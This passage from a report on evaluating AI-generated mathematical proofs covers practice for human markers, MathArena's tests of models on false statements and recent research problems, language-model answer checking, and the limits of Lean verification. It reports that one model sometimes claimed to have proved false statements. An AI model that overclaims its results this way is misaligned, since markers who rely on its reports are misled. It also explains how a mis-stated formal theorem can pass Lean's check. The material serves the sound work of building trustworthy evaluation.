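Human markers might also improve by practising on model errors, but there is little direct evidence for this. Petrov and colleagues' experts did a trial round first, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked through warm-up examples, but neither study compared them with markers who had no practice. This training would need updating as the mistakes worth looking for change with new models.

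*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on problems from recent mathematics papers. The best overall score rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in about a year. One of its tests asks a model to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the marker can reject it without following the argument.

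On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol, the top-scoring model, never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a separate set of questions, it described every wrong final answer as a guess, so a marker could have concentrated on the answers it called guesses. Marking the 2025 olympiad proofs this way would have been disastrous. The method would still be unsafe for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, which sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.

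Automated marking also works well when the task is narrow. MathArena uses a language model to decide whether a final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, and the model decided correctly for 99.65% of past responses. Checking a final answer is much easier than judging a proof, and it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a proof assistant can make all five shortcuts unnecessary. In Lean, the best-known example, people or models write a statement and its proof precisely enough for a program to check every step. If the program accepts the proof, nobody needs to consider how fluent it is, whether its author can solve easier problems, or which steps to sample. MathArena includes a test in which models must use Lean to prove results from recent papers.

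Petrov and colleagues also point out that a minor error can make Lean reject an otherwise valid proof, so Lean is poorly suited to giving credit for mostly correct reasoning. Most mathematicians also write their proofs in ordinary language. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) described automatic translation into formal languages as brittle, so it had experts mark 435 model-written proofs in their original form.

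Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A model could prove that two different natural numbers a and b exist with a − b = 0, and Lean would accept the proof, although the statement is false in ordinary arithmetic.

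A missing condition or a faulty definition can cause the same problem less obviously. For instance, if no number can meet a condition, any claim about the numbers that meet it is true. The person checking has to read the statement and every new definition it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. A spot check isn't enough, because one wrong symbol can turn the statement into a different theorem.
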